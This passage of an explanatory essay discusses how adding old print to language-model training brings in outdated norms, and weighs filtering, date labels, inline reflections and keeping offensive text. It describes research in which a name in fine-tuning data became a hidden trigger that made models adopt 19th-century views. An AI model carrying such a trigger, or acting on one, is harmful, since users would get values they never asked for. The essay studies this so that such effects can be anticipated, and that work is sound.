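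The rule keeps out modern vocabulary better than it keeps out modern opinions. If a passage says, "It is wrong for a wife to seek paid work," the answer "It is right for a wife to seek paid work" fails only because "right" does not appear in the passage. "It is not wrong for a wife to seek paid work" would pass if "not" is on the list of function words. Such reversals are probably rare, because the answers stay close to their sources. A subtler risk is that the model that filtered the pairs kept passages more often when they sound reasonable today.

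The restriction doesn't seem to have ruined TypewriterLM. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5 percent of its comparisons with GPT-1900, a vintage model fine-tuned on answers that modern models wrote freely. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so it might have won easily without the restriction.

Post-training can also bring out what a base model has already learned. In the test of historical events, the base version of talkie scored 9 percent on events before its cutoff, while the instruction-tuned version scored 53 percent. Most of that knowledge presumably came from pretraining, and fine-tuning taught the model to answer questions. For the same reason, a test of a base model's values could miss much of what the model has learned.

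### Outdated bird names

Fine-tuning can bring out old norms in a modern model too. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker effect in one open model and no significant effect in another, Qwen3-8B.

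Clarke and colleagues found a way to produce the effect in small open models. They put the name "Michael" before each request that was answered with an outdated bird name, such as "Arctic Yager". They then added requests from "James" or "Alice" that were answered with still-current bird names from the same book. Finally, they asked the models ten general questions, on subjects such as immigration, disease and the division of labour between men and women, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer sounded like the 19th century.

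| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen3-8B, asked by Michael | Gemma 3 4B, asked by Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 600 outdated names only | 8% | At most 10% |
| 600 outdated and 20,000 current names | 72% | 77% |

When James or Alice asked, the average stayed at or below about 6 percent. The extra training alone doesn't explain the rise, because Gemma reached only 8 percent when the researchers used 100 outdated names and kept the total number of examples and training steps the same. Replacing the current bird names with general instructions and answers also produced almost no effect.

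The researchers' explanation is that a model needs to see different people get different answers to the same question. If every example is a request from Michael with an outdated answer, the model can learn to give outdated answers to anyone who asks about birds. Once James and Alice ask the same thing and get current names, Michael is the only cue that predicts the old ones. The model then uses that cue on other subjects too.

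The percentages in the table are probably too high. One of the researchers read 220 answers from related runs with Gemma that Claude had marked as 19th-century, and found that only 56 percent showed a coherent 19th-century persona. Many of the others just contained scraps of old-fashioned language. A second, stricter reader accepted even fewer. The score also combines all ten questions, so it doesn't show how often the models expressed, for example, old views about women.

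Still, a list of birds contains no opinions about immigration or marriage, so the old opinions the models expressed must have come mostly from their earlier training. Fine-tuning only made them more likely to appear. This fits the second view, that pretraining leaves tendencies behind, but it also shows that the last stage of training strongly affects which of those tendencies users see.

An assistant with more old print in its pretraining would have more 19th-century material to draw on, and something as minor as a name could trigger it to do so. A developer might train a model on a few hundred period dialogues alone and find no change in its values, then mix those dialogues with thousands of similar modern ones and get an assistant that adopts Victorian values whenever the trigger appears.

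## Should rejected norms be filtered out, labelled or kept?

Developers who want to train on more old print, but don't want an assistant that opposes votes for women, have three options. They can delete the pages that defend rejected norms, label them so that the model can tell them apart from current text, or keep them unchanged and rely on post-training. Researchers have tried all three with abusive web text, but have hardly tested them on the norms in old print. Labelling looks the most promising, partly because the software that would choose which pages to delete works badly on old books.

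### How filters choose what to delete

The simplest filters drop every page from a listed website or every page that contains a listed word. A toxicity classifier is more flexible. It is a small model, trained on comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, that scores any new text, usually from 0 to 1. A developer picks a threshold and deletes any text that scores above it.

A toxicity classifier learns whatever separates toxic comments from the rest. Words about race or violence are useful clues in online comments, but often not in old books. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, ran one such classifier on public-domain books and newspapers. It gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to both a Bible passage about what the Israelites may eat and a newspaper report about a drunk man who attacked his mother with a razor. A French inscription from a church bell,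 in capitals and garbled by OCR, got 0.97. Word lists have similar problems. In one collection of old newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or some other animal.

*Chronoberg* (Hegde, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested hate-speech classifiers on 25,061 English books from 1750 to 2000. The flagged sentences included "Black should never be worn at a wedding" and one about people carrying faggots, which then meant bundles of firewood.

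To estimate how common such mistakes are, the researchers built a dictionary of how pleasant each word was in each 50-year period. They started from ratings by people today and gave every word the average rating of words that appeared in similar contexts at the time. "Homeless", for example, fell from 0.11 in the late 18th century to −0.56 in the late 20th, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then scored the sentences that one classifier had flagged as hateful, and 59 percent of those from the earlier periods came out positive, compared with 50 percent from the later ones.

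Hegde and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier has more trouble with older text. But their dictionary rates about half of the sentences in the books as positive, so a classifier that flagged sentences at random would have got a similar result. Either the classifier is nearly useless on books or pleasantness is a poor test for hatred. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since the sentence "As a race, as a family, the blacks have no loyalty" scores −0.02, which is nearly neutral. A bigger worry for anyone who wants to filter an archive is that the classifier and OpenAI's moderation tool disagreed about 85 percent of the time, so the choice of filter would largely determine which pages are removed.

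### A classifier for old print

Arnett and colleagues built Celadon, a classifier for scanned archives. They scored about 15 passages by hand for bias about race or origin, sex, religion and disability, and for violence. Each score runs from 0, for a neutral mention, to 3, for openly promoting hatred or violence. They used these examples to refine their instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, which then scored 2 million passages in nine languages. They trained Celadon on about 640,000 of the results. Celadon scores 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours.

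Celadon's accuracy was 70 to 75 percent after the researchers corrected for most passages scoring 0. This figure measures how often Celadon's scores match Llama's, and people checked Llama's scores on very few passages. *Common Corpus* also warns that Celadon may not work on web pages without changes, so a developer with a mixed corpus would need at least two filters.

Arnett and colleagues don't want to delete much, because old text in the public domain is scarce. They add up each passage's five scores and leave passages with low totals unchanged. Llama writes a content warning for passages that total 4 to 6, or that have one score of 3 and zeros for the rest. It rewrites passages that total 7 or more.

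Under these thresholds, Llama can rewrite a mildly offensive page and leave a more hateful one intact. No category can score above 3, so a passage must score in at least three categories to reach 7, the total at which Llama rewrites it. A page that calls for violence against black people could get the highest scores for race and violence and still total only 6, so it would keep its wording and get a warning. A page with milder remarks about foreigners, women, Catholics and disabled people could reach 7 and be rewritten.

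Rewriting also falsifies the record. When a passage contains only abuse, Llama may turn it into a text against prejudice. A model trained on the new version would learn that someone in 1890 held a view he despised.

### What else a filter removes

Filters often delete descriptions of abuse along with the abuse itself. Llama most often gave scores above 0 for violence, and it reacted to almost any description of a violent event. A formerly enslaved man's account of a whipping could therefore score as high as a threat to whip someone. A filter that reacts mainly to violent words would delete that account but keep George Fitzhugh's defence of slavery, which claims that slaves were the happiest people in the world and contains no violence or slurs.

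People can make the same mistake. One passage that Arnett and colleagues scored by hand is a newspaper item predicting that John Mercer Langston, a black politician contesting the result of a congressional election in Virginia, will not get the seat. The annotators gave it a 3 for racial bias because it discusses systems that would keep a black candidate out of office. The item is contemptuous of Langston, so the score may be right, but the same reason would apply to an article protesting against his exclusion.

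Filtering removes more text from some groups than from others. Arnett and colleagues cite research showing that pornography filters also remove writing by or about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. Archives contain little of either kind of text even before filtering.

Most rejected norms would pass through all of these filters, because toxicity classifiers detect offensive language, and an article based on the assumption that a wife should obey her husband can be polite throughout. Filtering an archive this way would mostly make its language cleaner.

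### Dates and quality marks

A label is text placed before a document to identify what kind of document it is. A developer could begin every document with its date and source, such as "1889, London, letter to a magazine". During training, the model would learn to predict different text after different labels, and a developer could later choose which label to use for the assistant.

The mixture formula shows why this might work. In the invented example about married women's paid work, suppose the archive makes up 5 percent of the training text. Suppose also that an 1890 label is 1,000 times more likely in the archive than on the web, and a 2026 label is 1,000 times less likely.

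| Label before a neutral question | Probability of condemnation |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| 1890 | 79% |
| 2026 | 10% |

(All numbers invented.)

With the modern label, the model answers as if it had not trained on the archive, although it trained on every page and can still explain what people in 1890 thought.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence for labelling. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, on 3.3 billion tokens. A toxicity classifier scored every sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. When prompted with the "good" marker, the trained model wrote text with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. Labelling also reduced toxicity more than deleting the worst documents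 did.

But the same classifier assigned the markers and scored the results, so the experiment could not reveal any mistakes the classifier made consistently. This would be a serious problem with old print. The classifier would mark a courteous argument against women's suffrage as "good", and that marker would then make the model more likely to repeat the argument. A date label requires no judgement about whether a text is good, although library catalogues do get dates wrong.

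### Comments inside the training text

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, from August 2026, goes further than labelling by adding a value judgement to the text. The researchers rated about 500 million documents for safety and selected all the harmful ones, which contained 5.5 percent of the tokens, plus an equally large random sample of harmless ones. For each selected document, a language model wrote a short first-person reflection based on a written list of values called a constitution. The reflection appears at a random point in the document and comments only on the text before it. It follows a special marker that also introduces the assistant's answers in post-training, so that the trained model connects those answers with the reflections.

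The reflections average 53 tokens and add about half a percent to the training text. The researchers trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with the reflections throughout, only in midtraining, or in both. Two other versions had no reflections, and one of these also skipped the harmful documents. All five then went through the same post-training.

In moral dilemmas about how an AI should act, the model trained with reflections throughout chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model that got reflections only in midtraining. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The ordinary model and the filtered model, which was trained without the harmful documents, both ranked learning and creativity highest, so filtering had done little to change the model's priorities.

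Some details make the method less attractive for old print. In tests with smaller models, third-person reflections and plain summaries barely improved results on questions about the constitution compared with using no reflections. A neutral note such as "This text reflects the attitudes of its time" might therefore have little effect on an assistant's values. The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training examples written in the same voice as the reflections, and it was only about 2 points in the smaller models. The researchers do not report repeated runs of the large models, and none of the tests involved outdated norms.

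Developers would also need to change how they select documents for reflections. A politely worded page from 1890 would probably count as harmless, and only about 6 percent of the harmless text got reflections. Even if a developer added reflections to the whole archive, they would all be based on one constitution from the 2020s, so the model would learn what people now think of 1890 but not that such judgements change.

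### Can models keep periods apart?

Date labels are useful only if a model can keep writing from different periods separate. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, keeping the same style. A program trained to estimate dates placed most of the continuations around the 21st century, even when GPT-4o had received 20 examples of period prose.

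Fine-tuning worked better. After training on about 2,000 passages, the smaller GPT-4o mini wrote continuations that the program could hardly distinguish from real ones by date. Experts did better in a separate test, where they had to pick out the authentic answer to a question from among three written by models. They chose the authentic answer 56 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30 percent. They found it harder to judge a single answer, partly because it raised questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

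Newer models are much better at this. On *Chronologic*, the September 2026 benchmark, a program that estimates dates usually places GPT-6 Astra's answers within four years of the target. The benchmark also provides some direct evidence on labels, because every question comes with a description of the date and source. Mixing up these descriptions lowered GPT-5.4's score for writing period passages from 68 to 54, so the model had been using them.

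Labelling a text with its date alone would not be enough. Sources disagree, for example, about how much Thomas Macaulay, a British official, mattered to the rise of Western education in India. The Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had started it themselves, long before Macaulay's memorandum on the subject. According to a colonial government report from 1882, Macaulay's advocacy decided the matter. Who wrote these two texts matters more than when they were written.

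Even the best models tend to exaggerate the past. They put "thee" and "thou" where no one would have said them and make female characters too pious. An assistant that does this would give a student a poor idea of what Victorians disagreed about.

These tests measure whether a model can write like someone from 1884 when asked to. Labelling also has to keep the norms of 1884 out of answers when nobody has asked for them, and no one seems to have tested whether it does. Labelling texts by date could even turn dates into triggers for old norms, like the name "Michael" in Clarke and colleagues' experiment. Someone who pastes in a letter from 1890 and asks for advice might then get advice that reflects the norms of that time.

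Hegde and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on books from five successive 50-year periods, one period at a time, then tested it again on the first. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by 13 percent on sentences whose words had kept their connotations and by 34 percent on sentences containing words whose connotations had changed. Training on the later books had partly overwritten the older meanings. A developer who adds an archive should therefore probably mix it with modern text instead of training on it separately.

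### Keeping offensive text in

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that training on some offensive text makes a model easier to correct. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a very clean collection of web pages, then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, kept the amount of clean text the same, and trained each version twice.

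The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how toxic the models' continuations were for prompts that included hostile statements about minorities. Steering means pushing a model's internal states away from the direction that represents toxicity while it generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
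| Fine-tuning on example dialogues | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, the model trained on the forum posts was more toxic than the model trained without them, but after each type of treatment it was less toxic. The difference was small with ordinary fine-tuning and large with preference training and steering. With steering, toxicity was lowest when forum posts made up 10 percent of the training data, and it rose again at larger shares.

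Li and colleagues explain this by how networks store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal states have dimensions, so rare concepts end up sharing directions with unrelated ones. In a toy experiment, a pattern's direction became more separate as the pattern became more frequent in the training data. If toxicity has its own direction, a developer can suppress it without damaging much else.

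Strong steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. But that model was still less toxic when the damage to prediction was about equal. Its toxicity was 8.2 with medium steering, compared with 19.8 for the clean model with strong steering.

This result fits Tice and colleagues' finding that including stories of misbehaving AI throughout pretraining left a model better behaved after post-training. The result is harder to apply to old print. Posts on 4chan are openly abusive, so a program can recognise the abuse and developers know what to train against. The belief that a wife should obey her husband may not have as clear a direction inside the model, and developers can't use post-training to correct a norm they never thought to look for. An ordinary web mix also contains more abuse than the unusually clean pages in this experiment, so adding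 offensive text to it might help less.

Keeping everything therefore makes sense only if someone corrects the model afterwards. A company that sells an assistant will do that, but a team that publishes a base model can't be sure its users will.

### Learning from moral change

Old norms are something for a developer to control, but they could also be the best reason to add old print. Most past societies accepted practices that later generations condemned, and there is no reason to think ours is an exception. Someone who has read confident defences of slavery by educated people has a reason to doubt confident defences of today's practices. But a model trained only on recent text learns about slavery mainly from people who already know it was wrong.

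Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, try to turn this idea into a method. They worry that assistants used by millions of people will keep repeating present values and so make them harder to improve. From 38 gigabytes of text, they made a stand-in for the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st by training Llama 3 further on that century's writing. They then measured each stand-in's values with 5,104 questions and set three tasks for an AI that learns from these stand-ins in order:

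- In Follow, the AI has to match the values of the current century.
- In Predict, it scores higher the more it resembles later centuries.
- In Coevolve, the stand-in also learns from the AI, and the score depends on whether the stand-in still moves towards the values of later centuries.

The simplest approach aligns the AI with each century as it comes. The alternative is to forecast where values are heading and align the AI with the forecast. For a straight-line forecast,

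$$\hat{v}_{n+1} = v_n + (v_n - v_{n-1})$$

where $v_n$ is 1 if century $n$ prefers the first of two answers and −1 if it prefers the second. If one century preferred the second answer and the next preferred the first, the forecast is 1 + 2 = 3, and the AI trains on three copies of the new preference. A more complicated version fits a curve through three centuries and looks two centuries ahead.

| Task | Current century | Straight-line forecast | Curved forecast |
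|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.75 |
| Predict | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Coevolve | 38.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

(Best score for each approach. Higher is better, but scores for different tasks are not comparable.)

Forecasting brought little benefit. Even on Predict, which rewards foresight, the best result came from matching the current century. With one of the two training algorithms, the curved forecast did better. Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory.

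The stand-ins are also doubtful. Stand-ins for different centuries gave very similar answers to questions about moral foundations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but each stand-in is a Llama model already trained on trillions of tokens of modern text, which could also explain the similarity. They acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Nearly all of the documents are in English.

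One objection to the idea itself is that, before any reform, far more published texts take the old norm for granted than attack it, so the old norm gets most of the weight in a base model's predictions. Someone who wants to teach a model about moral change could reply that the model would learn by comparing periods, and that a few good objections are enough to show that people could have known better. But the model can make that comparison only if each text comes with its date. Without dates, sermons from 1850 and 1950 just contribute to the same average, which is another argument for labels.

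Another objection is that a trend is not necessarily progress. *ProgressGym* counts every step towards later centuries as an improvement. Qiu and colleagues call this neutral because they make no assumption about which direction progress takes, but treating later values as better is itself a moral assumption. Someone in 1925 who extended the previous forty years' trend in American law would have predicted more racial segregation and forced sterilisation. *Bounded Morality* (2026) avoids the problem by defining progress as better performance on a fixed moral objective, but an archive can't supply that objective.

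A model could learn from the reasons people gave for changing their minds, rather than from the direction in which norms changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response to a change in people's preferences depends on whether the change is arbitrary or comes from new values, and that records of their choices don't show which. Old print often contains reasons. When Frederick Douglass spoke about the Fourth of July, he held his audience to the principles they were celebrating. Dadabhai Naoroji did the same when he called British rule in India "un-British". A model that learned this form of argument could apply it to practices that people still accept, without assuming that norms improve over time.

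Still, a persuasive reason can be a bad one, and supporters of forced sterilisation published reasons too. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that even if there are objective moral facts, that doesn't give us a method for getting from data about behaviour to the correct values. An archive records what people said, but someone still has to decide which of them were right. The same is true of the web, so this is no reason to prefer recent text.

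*Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under it, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, because their current wishes may be confused. Two centuries of print are at best a partial record of that process, because women's wages also rose, contraception improved, and many more people gained the vote during that time. Print alone can't show how much of the change in moral opinion came from better arguments and how much from such events. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that people's values would ever converge.

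Researchers could test whether a model can learn anything useful from this record by training it on dated text up to 1900 and asking which accepted practices of its time are hardest to defend by the principles that people then professed. Historians would list beforehand both practices that people later abandoned for good reasons and changes that turned out to be mistakes. A model that only followed trends would endorse both kinds of change, while one that had learned to weigh the arguments should do better at telling them apart. Today's models trained only on old text are probably too weak for this test, and a stronger one would need training data carefully cleared of later text, since a single history book from 1970 could reveal the answers.
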